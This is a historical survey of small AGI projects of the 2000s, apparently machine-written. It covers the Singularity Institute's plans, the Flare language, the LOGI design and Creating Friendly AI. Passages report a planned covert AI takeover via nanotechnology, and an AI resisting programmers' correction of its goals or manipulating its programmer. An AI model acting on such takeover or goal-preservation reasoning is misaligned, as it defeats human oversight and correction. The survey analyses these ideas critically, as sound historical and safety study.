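# Small-team AGI projects of the 2000s and what became of them

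## The small AGI projects of the 2000s and the assumptions they shared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can learn and solve problems in most of the domains humans can. It was the original goal of AI research in the 1950s, but by 2000 few researchers still pursued it directly. A few small groups then took it up again. One was the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit with three founders. The mathematician Ben Goertzel led the companies Webmind and Novamente and, later, the open-source project OpenCog. Peter Voss ran a company called Adaptive AI, and the computer scientist Pei Wang developed a reasoning system, NARS, largely on his own. Two companies that modelled AI on the brain, Numenta and Vicarious, followed in 2005 and 2010.

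Some of the founders expected a working general AI to improve itself far beyond human ability, and thought a team the size of theirs could start this process. The outcomes of their projects are therefore limited evidence on whether a small group could start a sudden takeover by AI.

### The terms

AGI is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which is software for one kind of task. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not play draughts or keep accounts. A general system would learn chess, then bookkeeping, then how to find a fault in a car engine, without a programmer rewriting it each time. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, the edited volume that gave the field its name, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) also wanted a general system to have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and control over its own activity.

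A seed AI starts below human level, but its makers build it to understand and improve its own design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, described the stages in his chapter for Goertzel and Pennachin's book. At first the program can only rearrange its code to run faster, as an ordinary optimizing compiler does. Later it understands what a piece of code is for, so it can recognise that two quite different ways of storing a list do the same job. Later still it can trace how changing a particular algorithm would affect the quality of its own thinking.

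Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI improves itself and the improved version makes the next improvement. For example, a program might rewrite its planning routine, then use the better planner to find a better way to organise its memory, which improves planning again. Yudkowsky contrasted this with human culture, where knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire but the brain stays the same. He wrote that human programmers would probably do nearly all the improving early on, and that nobody could count on bootstrapping from an unintelligent core.

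The term "recursive self-improvement" is now used more loosely than it was in the 2000s. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, who distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories' productivity compounds. The groups of the 2000s meant something close to the maximalist version.

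A fast takeoff, or "foom", is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within days to months. A laboratory might have a program in March that does research about as well as one of its staff, and by June a program whose work none of them can understand. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test, which Cunningham reproduces. Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. Christiano also described fast takeoff as a breakthrough within a small group. That description combines the speed of the change with the size of the project, but a company with thousands of employees might also have a sudden breakthrough.

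Small-team takeoff is a fast takeoff that one small project starts with modest computing power. It is often pictured as a "brain in a box in a basement", with perhaps ten programmers and a rack of servers, and nobody outside the building aware of what they have made. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated its plausibility on a blog in late 2008.

### AI research around 2000

Most earlier attempts at general intelligence were symbolic: programs manipulated explicit statements according to rules. Goertzel and Pennachin reviewed the best known. The General Problem Solver broke a goal into ever smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could handle each one; it solved puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi but learned nothing. In the Cyc project, which Doug Lenat began in the mid-1980s, trained staff entered common-sense knowledge as logical formulas. Japan's Fifth Generation project tried to build a whole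 intelligent system and failed. After these projects, research on general intelligence had a reputation like that of work on perpetual motion machines, and researchers could get quicker results and steadier funding from chess, medical diagnosis or theorem proving.

Voss caricatured the situation in the same volume. He wrote that 80% of people working in AI did not believe in general intelligence as a concept. Of those who did, 80% thought a human-level machine impossible or very distant, 80% of the remainder worked on narrow projects for commercial or academic reasons, and 80% of those left had a poor conceptual framework. Taken literally, that leaves fewer than two researchers in a thousand. *Origin of the Term AGI* (2019) cites his recollection that he and a few colleagues searched just after 2000 and found similarly few, about a dozen others working in this direction.

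Neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units, were out of favour too. *Artificial General Intelligence or AGI* (2024) describes them as a fringe approach until 2012, when researchers successfully combined them with graphics processors and large amounts of data. "Fringe" is a little strong, since banks were already using them to read cheques in the 1990s, but few people then saw them as a route to general intelligence. Some of the small groups did borrow from them. Voss, for example, stored patterns in a self-organising network. But he also wanted funding for neglected research areas, including incremental, real-time learning, which he contrasted with backpropagation, the training method behind the later success of neural networks.

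The web boom meanwhile supplied money, most directly to Webmind, which Goertzel and colleagues started in 1997 and which investors backed as an internet company. The boom also encouraged optimism about AI. The writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge had predicted in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and falling hardware prices seemed to bear him out. In Goertzel and Pennachin's volume, Yudkowsky compared hardware progress with evolution. He wrote that five million years of evolution had given humans about six times the prefrontal brain capacity of other primates, while computing power, doubling every eighteen months, would grow sixfold in 3.9 years. He added that intelligence depended more on software than on hardware, but still found the comparison impressive.

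### How the groups found one another

Few people worked in the field and established conferences had little room for them, so much of their discussion took place on mailing lists. One was the Extropians list, for futurists who hoped technology would extend human life and intelligence. *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) preserves part of a two-week argument there over whether humans could understand anything about minds far beyond their own. Yudkowsky sent his "Plan to Singularity" to that list and two others on 1 January 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The first message on a more specialised list, SL4 (for "Shock Level Four"), followed on 6 February, and the Singularity Institute was founded in July.

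The mailing lists overlapped heavily. Bill Hibbard (2006) argued with Yudkowsky about machine learning in *Re: Two draft papers*, a message he sent to SL4 and copied to the Extropians' chat list, a transhumanist list and a separate list on AGI.

People moved between projects as well. Shane Legg worked for Goertzel, then for Voss, and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Novamente adopted some ideas from Wang's NARS. In 2007 Goertzel became the Singularity Institute's director of research while still running Novamente, and a grant from the institute helped start OpenCog the next year, as Timelines records. Because the six projects shared staff, money and ideas, they carry less weight as evidence than six independent projects would.

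The name "artificial general intelligence" came from the same circle. Goertzel (2011) recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin, his colleague at Webmind and Novamente, were editing a book with the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". Voss gives a slightly different account in *Origin of the Term AGI*, in which he, Goertzel and Legg chose the term together. Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technology and its dangers. Goertzel objected to the existing term "strong AI" because it implied that existing programs were "weak", and because philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds.

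Springer published the book in November 2006 with a 2007 copyright date. Its twelve chapters include accounts of Novamente, NARS, Adaptive AI's system and Yudkowsky's seed AI, as well as mathematical work by Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber. The editors wrote that none of the approaches had been "terribly successful yet" and that, since the approaches contradicted one another, a good share of the contributors had to be seriously wrong. An annual AGI conference with published proceedings followed, starting at the University of Memphis in March 2008. At the 2010 conference, Goertzel presented a formal measure of how general an intelligence is, as distinct from how great it is.

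### The projects side by side

The sizes below are rough.

| Project | Founder | Start | Approximate size | Central idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins | 2000 | Three founders, then a few staff | A seed AI that improves its own design and stays friendly to humans |
| Webmind, Novamente, OpenCog | Ben Goertzel and colleagues | 1997, 2001, 2008 | Over 100 at Webmind's peak; far fewer at Novamente; OpenCog also drew volunteers | Many AI methods working together on one shared store of knowledge |
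| Adaptive AI | Peter Voss | 2001 | About a dozen | A small core of learning abilities, with the rest acquired through teaching and experience |
| NARS | Pei Wang | 1980s (doctoral thesis 1995) | One researcher, later with students | A logic for reasoning with too little knowledge and too little time |
| Numenta | Jeff Hawkins, Donna Dubinsky, Dileep George | 2005 | A few dozen | Learning principles taken from the neocortex |
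| Vicarious | D. Scott Phoenix, Dileep George | 2010 | Two founders, later several dozen | Brain-inspired models that learn from few examples, beginning with vision |

Numenta and Vicarious are less typical of the group. They started later, had little to do with the mailing lists, and had more money. Hawkins had already made a fortune in handheld computers, and Vicarious raised tens of millions of dollars from Silicon Valley investors. By comparison, the investor Peter Thiel matched donations to the Singularity Institute's 2005–06 fundraiser only up to $100,000, according to Timelines.

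The comparison includes two companies that also bet on a new design but could pay for engineers and equipment. They help check whether lack of money explains what the poorer projects failed to do. Vicarious is also useful because it was already at work when neural networks took over the field in 2012, and had to decide what to do about them.

### What they took for granted

Three assumptions run through most of this work, though nobody at the time set them out as a list:

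1. The missing ingredient is the right design. Progress depends on a correct account of how the parts of a mind fit together, and much less on more data or computing power.
2. A handful of people can find that design and build it.
3. Ordinary hardware can run the result, or soon will.

The belief in design is clearest in how the founders explained earlier failures. Goertzel and Pennachin blamed the collapse of the Fifth Generation project on its lack of a theory of mind, and thought other researchers were wrong to respond by giving up on whole systems. They also relied on a theoretical result by Hutter, who had described a program that, with unlimited computing power, would do as well as possible by any chosen measure of success. They concluded that the remaining problem was efficiency. Voss's company accordingly built prototypes that handled small amounts of low-resolution data, and dealt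 with scaling up only in theory. This approach is sensible if the design is what matters, but it is a serious mistake if general ability appears only at large scale, because a small prototype would then give almost no indication of what a bigger one could do.

Lenat disagreed from outside the group. For him the largest missing piece was knowledge, and a big staff had to enter it by hand.

Confidence in small teams rested on postponing parts of the problem. Voss expected AGI to be hard, but much easier than most experts thought, because its builders could leave robotics, language and formal logic for later and concentrate on the learning ability of a young child or an ape. Once the core worked, people would teach it the rest. The Singularity Institute put more weight on talent; in 2003 Yudkowsky was asking SL4 for "extremely bright programmers", as Timelines notes. Goertzel's projects involved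 more people. Webmind had more than a handful, and OpenCog invited outside contributors, with eleven interns in the summer of 2008 alone.

They disagreed most about hardware. Voss reported that his prototype ran on a single PC with a 2 GHz processor and 512 megabytes of memory, but he expected to need "very substantial resources" to reach human-level capacity. Goertzel and Pennachin thought desktop machines might run AGI comfortably in ten or twenty years, though they admitted that existing prototypes were extremely demanding.

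In the same book, Yudkowsky gave the brain 10<sup>14</sup> synapses and neurons that fire at most 200 times a second. He counted each synaptic signal as roughly one arithmetic operation, which gives a ceiling of 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. Voss's PC, at one operation per clock cycle, performed 2 × 10<sup>9</sup>, ten million times fewer. At one doubling every eighteen months, a PC would need about 35 years to reach that ceiling. Neurons rarely fire at their maximum rate, so the true gap was smaller, but anyone who hoped for AGI on ordinary machines within a decade was relying on software that used each operation far better than the brain does. Yudkowsky thought this possible because a computer can run long chains of simple steps much faster than neurons can, and a program could inspect and change its own code.

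Wang differed on this point. He defined intelligence as the capacity to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. He therefore considered a shortage of computing power part of the problem to be solved, and thought no faster machine would remove it.

Only some of the projects aimed to build a machine that would rewrite itself. The wiki entry *Seed AI* lists the Singularity Institute, OpenCog and Adaptive AI as pursuing that goal. Wang gave NARS a fixed logic and let it learn within those rules, and Hawkins has publicly rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion. Their projects provide evidence about whether a small team can build a general AI, but almost none about how fast such an AI would then improve.

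## The Singularity Institute's plan to build AI and its Flare programming language

Eliezer Yudkowsky was twenty when he published his plan for the Singularity Institute in January 2000, about seven months before the organisation existed. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed a nonprofit that would use a seed AI to bring about the Singularity, which he defined as the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. The idea came to him in April 1999, when he saw how some programming techniques he was collecting could lead to a program that could rewrite itself.

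### The plan of January 2000

Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target for finishing the project, and preferred 2005, because he wanted a superhuman AI to exist before advanced nanotechnology. He expected that machines able to build things molecule by molecule would make weapons powerful enough to end human life, and he thought nanotechnology was more likely to do so than any other technology. He believed a superhuman AI could prevent this if it came first. The dates were his guess at how soon the AI had to be ready, not when it was most likely to be finished.

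At this point Yudkowsky did not believe a small team could do the work. He wrote that a true mind was "simply too complex to be developed by any one project" with realistic funding. Earlier researchers had hoped that a few simple principles would be enough if they added a lot of hardware or knowledge. Yudkowsky thought a mind needed a great deal of original code, and that a project working alone would spend all its money writing and testing a few basic algorithms. He took as his model the World Wide Web, where small groups had written the core technology and people all over the world had supplied the content.

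The plan has fourteen technological stages, which Yudkowsky worked out backwards from the last. They fall into three main steps.

The first was an open-source AI core called Aicore. It would supply general abilities, such as pursuing goals and analysing causes, and other programmers would add a module for each subject. A module for a company's cash flow, for example, would contain data structures for payments and debts, and small routines that detected simple facts about them. If Aicore had already learned to look for anomalies elsewhere, it could soon look for them in the accounts. Yudkowsky wanted the first version to match Eurisko, a program by Doug Lenat that had produced new ideas in game-playing and chip design.

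An industry would then grow around this core, selling AI tools to programmers. Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter, because people have a visual cortex for seeing but nothing comparable for reading code. An AI that found bugs and maintained programs would save companies money, which would give them a reason to improve it. Each improvement would also bring the AI closer to understanding its own code. Copies of the AI around the world would share what they learned, and eventually a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) could optimise itself.

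The last step was the seed AI, which Yudkowsky called Elisson. The Institute would probably have to build it in a central project, starting from the best version of Aicore and explaining every part of the design in a form the AI could understand and change. When Elisson showed enough promise, the staff would run it on the most powerful computer they could get, perhaps rented for a few days for a couple of million dollars. Yudkowsky expected recursive self-improvement to carry it quickly through human-level intelligence.

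Yudkowsky went on to describe a takeover by the AI. It would develop full nanotechnology in about two days in a small laboratory in the Institute's basement, using a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. Tiny machines would then spread unnoticed until there were enough to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. He admitted that he was no expert on nanotechnology and might be completely wrong about this part.

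This is close to the "brain in a box in a basement", except that in the January plan the box came after an entire industry had spent a decade developing most of what went into it.

Yudkowsky expected to start with one or two full-time developers. On a budget of $100,000 to $1 million, he would work on Aicore and a second person would work on Flare, a new programming language. A major sponsor would allow a couple of dozen staff. He put the full programme at $100 million to $1 billion or more, and said that even the orders of magnitude were guesses. He also wrote that a couple of dozen people could probably reach the Singularity if they had unlimited time. This is in tension with his claim that a mind was too complex for any single project, and it suggests that he wanted the industry largely for speed.

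He estimated that Flare would take six months to a year to reach its first open release, and that Aicore would need two or three years to do something impressive. He did not expect a substantial number of users before the fourth year, which would leave six years for everything else. He called all these development times wild guesses.

Yudkowsky wanted the engineers to decide the AI's design, including its goals. He feared that a board of directors would lose its nerve at the last moment or insist on unworkable rules, so he wanted staff to have the right to leave with the code and start again elsewhere. He also wanted the project to be ready to move abroad or develop its software anonymously if a government banned AI research.

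### From an industry to a private team

The three founders incorporated the Singularity Institute in Georgia on 27 July 2000. According to Timelines, the Institute gave its main purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" in its filings with the US tax authority, and kept this wording until 2006.

On 1 September, five weeks after the founding, Yudkowsky marked large parts of the plan obsolete. In a note at the top, he wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary and that the Institute did not currently intend to use open-source methods. A private research team would develop the seed AI, and he replaced the whole earlier timeline with three stages of that AI.

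His main stated reason was a better understanding of seed AI, which might make it possible to build one with fewer resources than he had thought. The note refers to the second version of his design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which he had rushed out that May for a meeting. That version preceded his 2002 paper on general intelligence. He kept the January strategy as a fallback in case the problem proved harder.

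This large change was based only on a design document. Nobody had built Aicore or a prototype of Elisson since January, so no experiment had shown that the work was smaller than it had looked then. The new plan was also the only one that three founders with little money could hope to carry out.

From September 2000, the Institute planned for a small team alone to bring about an AI takeoff. This revision also removed a useful check. Under the January plan, programmers outside the Institute would have tried each version of Aicore, and if the theory of mind behind it was wrong, they would probably have found it useless within a few years. A private team would not discover such an error until it had built something itself.

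### How Flare was supposed to work

Flare stayed in the revised plan and remained open-source. In January 2000 Yudkowsky had half a megabyte of notes on the language but no finished design. He had wanted to start with Flare because it would be much easier to build than an AI and easier to explain to volunteers, and because an early success would give the Institute some credibility.

In a mailing-list message of 16 July 2001 (*PROJ*), Yudkowsky wrote that the Flare project had no funding but that a programmer in Atlanta was interested in leading it as a part-time volunteer. About a week later, he announced its formal launch under Dmitriy Myshkin (*Fwd*). The project eventually listed a team of five: Myshkin as manager, Yudkowsky on specifications and architecture, a senior architect and two software engineers.

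Flare was based on XML, a text format in which named tags enclose data and can be nested. A person with two arms might appear as `<human><arms>2</arms></human>`. Nesting the tags produces a tree, and anyone can add a branch without disturbing the others. Flare would store both data and programs as such trees. The Singularity Institute (2001) called the language "annotative" because a program could attach a note to any part of the tree, including another note.

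Programmers would write in FlareSpeak, a notation resembling Python, instead of typing all these tags. An editor would turn the FlareSpeak into the stored tree, called FlareCode. According to the Flare project's *Idioms of Flare*, the editor would never save the FlareSpeak text but would generate it from the tree each time someone opened the file, so one programmer could read the keywords in French and another in English.

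Flare's planar annotations let modules keep notes in separate compartments, called planes, so that notes with the same name would not clash. A module called "society" could record Bob's social status by writing `bob%society.status = 19`. Other modules would not see this entry unless they looked in the "society" plane, so they would not mistake it for one of Bob's ordinary properties or overwrite it.

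The same method would work on code. Take an invented procedure, `sum_to`, which adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, one at a time. In simplified form, its tree might look like this:

```
<procedure>
  <name>sum_to</name>
  <body>start at 0; add 1, then 2, and so on up to n</body>
  <p-tuning>
    <side_effects>none</side_effects>
    <test>sum_to(100) must give 5050</test>
  </p-tuning>
</procedure>
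```

The part labelled `p-tuning` is a planar annotation. It has no effect on the sum. It tells any program that looks there that the procedure should change nothing else in the system, and it supplies a test. An AI trying to improve its own code could then proceed as follows:

1. It reads the notes and learns what the procedure must do and must not do.
2. It copies the procedure and replaces the body with the formula n × (n + 1) / 2.
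3. It runs the copy. If the new code changes anything outside itself, Flare reports an error.
4. It checks that the answer for 100 is still 5050 and compares the running times. The old version needs 100 additions, and the new one needs one addition, one multiplication and one division.
5. It keeps the faster version and adds a note on what it changed.

The Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) says that without notes explaining a procedure's purpose, a program would have to work it out from the instructions alone, which an early AI would not be clever enough to do. Flare would also save the researchers from having to become compiler specialists before they could begin.

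But Flare would not have helped with step 2. The AI would still have to think of the formula, and finding a better way to reason is far harder than finding a shortcut for a sum. The Institute acknowledged this in *Goals of Flare*, estimating that nine-tenths of self-improving AI, or perhaps 97 per cent, is cognitive science with little connection to programming languages.

### What programmers thought of the design

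Lisp, which AI researchers had used since around 1960, was the best-known language in which programs are also data. Lisp programmers were mostly scornful of Flare. In August 2001, Conley asked a Lisp discussion group whether the new language might make AI easier to write (*Representing code as XML*, 2001). Kaz Kylheku replied that "the authors don't have a clue", saying they had confused a way of printing programs with their underlying structure. Erik Naggum advised learning Common Lisp first, and thought languages that added only a feature or two to existing ones were about to die. Another participant disliked having to depend on a special editor.

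Kylheku's most serious objection concerned self-modification, which was Flare's purpose. In Lisp, the text matches the tree almost exactly, so a program that takes code apart and reassembles it works with the same forms that a person reads. If it produces nonsense, the programmer can print the result and look for the mistake. FlareSpeak put a second notation on top of the tree. A program might build a tree that no FlareSpeak text could represent, just as a loop with four parts can't be written in a language whose loops have three.

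Kylheku wrongly thought the translation ran only from FlareSpeak to the tree, but his objection still holds. The Institute required editors to display every valid program, but a program that experiments on itself will often produce invalid ones, which are the ones a programmer most needs to read.

Yudkowsky had answered some of these criticisms before the launch. In June, Yudkowsky (2001) argued in *Flare vs LISP* that Flare would let one module safely add data to another module's object, and would let a third find out what the addition meant. He wrote that Lisp lacked the means to keep the names of such additions apart. This was overstated, since Common Lisp has packages for separating one module's names from another's. But it had no standard way to attach a note to an arbitrary piece of data, such as the number 2, so Flare did offer something new. Yudkowsky also explained that by XML he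 meant an extensible tree whose parts carry information about themselves, and that the angle brackets mattered only for saving or inspecting a file.

Conley was more sympathetic than the people who answered him. He thought Flare was meant to make self-modifying programs easier to write, but he could not see how it would do so or whether Lisp already did. People were still having much the same argument in March 2004, when Mark Waser told the SL4 mailing list that an XML-compatible language would make it easier for programs to generate and change other programs. Samantha Atkins replied that Lisp already met that need.

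### Cancellation

The Singularity Institute (2001) hoped to write the first line of code in late August 2001. The Flare project produced a website and several documents that described the language's goals and features and included short code samples, but it never delivered a usable language. The Institute cancelled the project in 2003. Timelines records the cancellation but gives no reason for it.

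The most likely explanation is that Flare had too few people and the Institute did not strictly need it. A new language needs an interpreter, libraries and an editor before anyone can do much with it, and the project had started with no money and a part-time leader. The Institute already expected to write at least its AI prototype in Python, imitating Flare's features where it could.

The AI itself was no further along. In April 2003, Yudkowsky appealed to the SL4 mailing list for programmers, whom he hoped to attract by writing a book about human rationality. He added that the Institute also needed an executive director.

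## The Singularity Institute's design for a self-improving, friendly AI

Besides the Flare programming language, the Singularity Institute needed a design for the AI itself, which Yudkowsky set out in two long documents. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described a goal system meant to keep a very powerful AI friendly to humans. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (LOGI; Yudkowsky, 2002) described the mind that would pursue those goals. He wrote LOGI for Goertzel and Pennachin's book on AGI and announced a draft on the SL4 mailing list in April 2002, more than four years before the book came out.

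### The case against simple principles

Yudkowsky blamed much of AI's poor record on "physics envy". Physicists have often found one equation underneath many phenomena, and he believed AI researchers were looking for a single process underneath intelligence. Researchers would announce that the secret was deduction, or parallel processing, build a program around it, and drop the idea when the program disappointed. The next project started over with another idea. He gave the example of Lenat's Eurisko, whose rules of thumb could modify one another. He thought its results were unprecedented, yet later programs, apparently including Lenat's own Cyc, hardly reused its methods.

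His main argument came from biology. Evolution does not favour simple designs, and the brain consists of many specialised parts that depend on one another. He compared these parts to organs, since a body without a heart stops working altogether rather than just working less efficiently. An AI would therefore need many different subsystems, designed to work together from the start, even if each was crude. He thought neural networks, search trees and genetic algorithms were popular largely because a programmer can build any of them without first building the rest of a mind. People could apply such methods to many kinds of problem, but he did not think this made the methods generally intelligent.

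The biological argument shows that a working mind is complicated, but not that somebody has to design the complexity. Evolution is a very simple process, which Yudkowsky described as design with an intelligence of zero, and it produced the brain because it had so much time. He was relying on human foresight to make up for not having that time.

### The five levels

LOGI divides the mind into five levels, each built on the one below. Yudkowsky thought the most damaging mistake in AI was to program a high level without the levels beneath it. He imagined researchers who did not know how a computer adds and tried to store the answer to every sum of two 32-bit numbers, which would take about eighteen billion billion entries. One level down, where a number is a string of bits, a few rules cover every case. He suspected that AI's trouble with common sense often arose because programmers were likewise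 storing endless facts that people work out by picturing the situation.

The lowest level above the hardware is code, which corresponds to neurons in the brain. It supplies the programs that make up the AI's senses and other basic subsystems, and Yudkowsky wanted programmers to write very little else. Flipping one bit in a program often crashes it, while a network of neurons usually carries on, so the designers would have to build in the error tolerance that brains get from their neurons.

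Sensory modalities come next. A modality such as vision extracts features from raw data in layers, such as edges, then surfaces, then objects. It supplies the experiences from which the AI learns concepts. It must also run in reverse, so that the AI can produce a mental image from a high-level feature. Yudkowsky proposed starting the AI in small simulated worlds, such as a table of billiard balls or a 100-by-100 Go board, with a sense designed for each. He advised against copying human eyesight.

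At the concept level the AI learns from those experiences. Suppose it has to find out which objects open a lock. After many attempts it detects that the successful ones have similar colours, and it stores the centre and spread of that cluster. It now has a concept of red, made from a feature that the modality supplied, which it can use as a building block in any number of thoughts. It needs the concept both to recognise red things and to imagine them, which is harder. A person who pictures a red lemon keeps the lemon's texture and shading rather than just filling in a lemon-shaped patch.

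Yudkowsky also worked through a harder concept, "five". A programmer could write a routine that counts billiard balls, but the AI could not take the routine apart, or use it to count groups of balls or its own thoughts. He preferred to have the AI remember one example of five things and pair its members with those of a new group. If neither group has members left over, the new group is a five. The AI can form the concept "more than five" by changing the test to require leftover members in the new group. It could learn such concepts through graded exercises, beginning with pegs and holes.

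A thought combines concepts to create or change a mental image. It is usually new and soon gone, though its concepts can be reused. When Yudkowsky tried to picture a "triangular light bulb", he saw a pyramid with smooth edges. His mind had to apply "triangular" to the bulb's shape rather than its colour, turn a flat triangle into a solid, and round off the edges because sharp glass cuts people. He estimated that this took less than a second.

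Deliberation, the top level, strings thoughts together to explain, predict, plan or design something. Someone designing a bicycle might think first of good transport, then of fast propulsion, pushing on the ground, a wheel, and finally spokes and tyres. In Yudkowsky's design, this procedure had to arise from the thought level rather than be written out by programmers, so that a contradiction or an unanswered question would redirect the AI's attention instead of stopping it.

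Ben Houston, a student of cognitive science and neuroscience in Ottawa, sent SL4 a list of objections the day after the announcement. Houston had studied neurons that could fire about 1,000 times a second, five times the limit Yudkowsky used. The difference hardly matters, since a 2 GHz processor still takes two million steps between two such signals. Houston's point about mental images is more damaging. As evidence that senses run in reverse, Yudkowsky had cited the mass of nerve fibres leading back from the visual cortex to an earlier stage of vision, and said they had no standard explanation. Houston answered that quite a few papers linked them to the control of image contrast. The fibres may do both jobs, but the other explanation makes them weaker evidence for a mechanism that LOGI requires.

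### A sense for code

The most valuable sense for a seed AI would be one for program code. Yudkowsky used colour vision as an example of how such a sense should work. Natural surfaces vary in roughly five to seven independent ways, so the eye's three colour channels cannot tell all of them apart. But a study of 622 measurements found that natural light varies in only three ways, and three channels are exactly enough to see a surface as the same colour at noon and at sunset. He concluded that a sense should pick out what stays the same when appearances change.

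In code, the thing that stays the same is the algorithm. His test case was the Fibonacci sequence (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), in which each number is the sum of the two before it. He wanted an AI to see a recursive program and an iterative program for this sequence as one piece of code, just as a person sees the same chess pawn after tipping it slightly. The two programs might look like this:

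```
recursive(n):
    if n < 2: return n
    return recursive(n-1) + recursive(n-2)

iterative(n):
    a, b = 0, 1
    repeat n times: a, b = b, a + b
    return a
```

For n = 5, both programs return 5, though line by line they have almost nothing in common. The recursive program calls itself for n = 4 and n = 3, and so on down to 1 and 0, which takes 15 calls in all. The iterative program starts from 0 and 1 and runs its loop five times.

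Yudkowsky posed the problem without listing the features that would solve it. One possible set has three layers:

1. Data flow: this layer drops the names and the order of the lines, and records only which values go into which others. In both programs, an addition turns two earlier results into a new one.
2. Repetition: this layer detects that the same addition occurs again and again, always on neighbouring members of a sequence. It drops the difference between a loop and a program that calls itself, and between working forwards and backwards.
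3. Boundaries: this layer adds the starting values, 0 and 1, and the place where the program stops.

Both programs then have the same description: F(0) = 0, F(1) = 1, and F(k) = F(k−1) + F(k−2) up to k = n. The AI could store the remaining details separately, as a person registers the angle of the pawn. These details include how much computation each program takes. For n = 30, the recursive program makes 2,692,537 calls, while the iterative one loops 30 times. If the features also ran in reverse, the AI could start from the shared description and produce the faster program.

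No such sense could work on all programs, because no general method exists for deciding whether any two programs compute the same thing. Yudkowsky did not need a sense that worked on all programs, and he thought one that handled every possible program equally well would probably extract the wrong information, since human vision also works only on the kinds of scene that occur in nature.

Small differences are a bigger problem, because the eye can usually ignore them but in code they may be all that matters. If the loop above starts from 1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, it returns 8 for n = 5. A sense for code has to ignore the large difference between a loop and a recursion while preserving the tiny one between 0 and 1. Yudkowsky called this very challenging and gave no method for finding features that would do it.

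### The argument for recursive self-improvement

The last part of LOGI assumes that somebody has built a mind of this kind and considers what would happen once it could change its own code. The argument has six steps.

1. People can build a general intelligence. Yudkowsky assumed this, and said so. He observed that 750 megabytes of DNA are enough to specify one, but that shows only that evolution could do it.
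2. An AI as capable as its programmers could improve its own code. He argued for this: humans had managed the programming, so a machine with equal general ability could learn to do it too. The step is sound if the first one is.
3. The AI could start making useful improvements before it reached human level. He argued this by analogy with optimizing compilers, which handle most low-level code better than people do because they are fast and never get bored. He also gave the AI a sense for code, which is an assumption.
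4. Improvements would make the AI better at finding further improvements. He argued for this too, and it is plausible for changes that affect how the AI thinks. It establishes that there is feedback, but not how strong the feedback is.
5. Each round of improvements would open up enough new ones to carry the AI to the next round. This is an assumption. Yudkowsky compared the process to a row of dominoes and admitted that he had no idea at what point an AI could keep going without human help, or how fast it would then progress.
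6. The AI would not stay at human level for long. He argued that humans are simply the first species clever enough to study the question, so a limit at exactly their level would be an extraordinary coincidence. This is a good argument against a barrier at that one point. It does not rule out a barrier, or a long slow stretch, somewhat above or below it.

A fast takeoff depends on the fifth step, and Yudkowsky's account of the early stages shows how it could fail. An AI with a fixed set of routines would use up the improvements it could find and stop. A better AI could search for more, but would need exponentially more computing power to keep making steady gains. He expected a sufficiently intelligent AI to get past this stage, but he could not say how intelligent it would have to be.

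He also mentioned that a small project might grow quickly if an important result attracted enough money to give the AI hundreds of times as much computing power. That could well happen, but the project's investors or donors would then know what it had made, so it would not be much like a secret "brain in a box in a basement".

### A goal that programmers can correct

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky ruled out safeguards that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because they would fail as the AI improved. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force. The AI therefore had to have the right goals or be willing to let people correct them.

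The AI would have a single supergoal, Friendliness, which it valued for its own sake. Everything else would be a subgoal, valuable only as far as the AI expected it to lead to Friendliness. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, doing A has a value of 23.75 and not doing it has a value of 8.94, so A is worth 14.81. An event with an 83% chance of leading to A is then worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If one of the reasons for doing A becomes less important, the AI recalculates, and both A and the event lose value.

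Self-improvement would be one of these subgoals, because a more capable friendly AI could do more for people. The AI would have no desire for any change that it expected to make it less friendly. Yudkowsky warned programmers not to make self-improvement a second supergoal, even if they wanted the AI to spend most of its time on it.

A young AI would not understand why many of its subgoals mattered, so the programmers would tell it, and it would treat what they said as evidence. Suppose it sees only a 10% chance that curiosity leads to discoveries. It expects the programmers to say so 90% of the time if this is true, and once in 10,000 times if it is false. When they do say so, its confidence rises to

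(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.0001) = 99.9%.

Nearly all of this increase comes from the belief that the programmers would hardly ever make the statement if it were false. The programmers would have to give the AI that belief too, although it could test their reliability later.

The programmers might also get the supergoal wrong. Yudkowsky imagined a programmer who tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. When he tries to correct it, it refuses, because a corrected AI would make fewer copies.

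Any AI that is certain of its supergoals has a reason to resist changes to them. Suppose it has three and the programmers want to delete one. Resisting is better by its present standards, because its future self will then pursue all three goals instead of two. A quick fix is to make the programmer's satisfaction the highest goal, but in Yudkowsky's story the AI then proposes to rewire the programmer's brain so that he is always satisfied.

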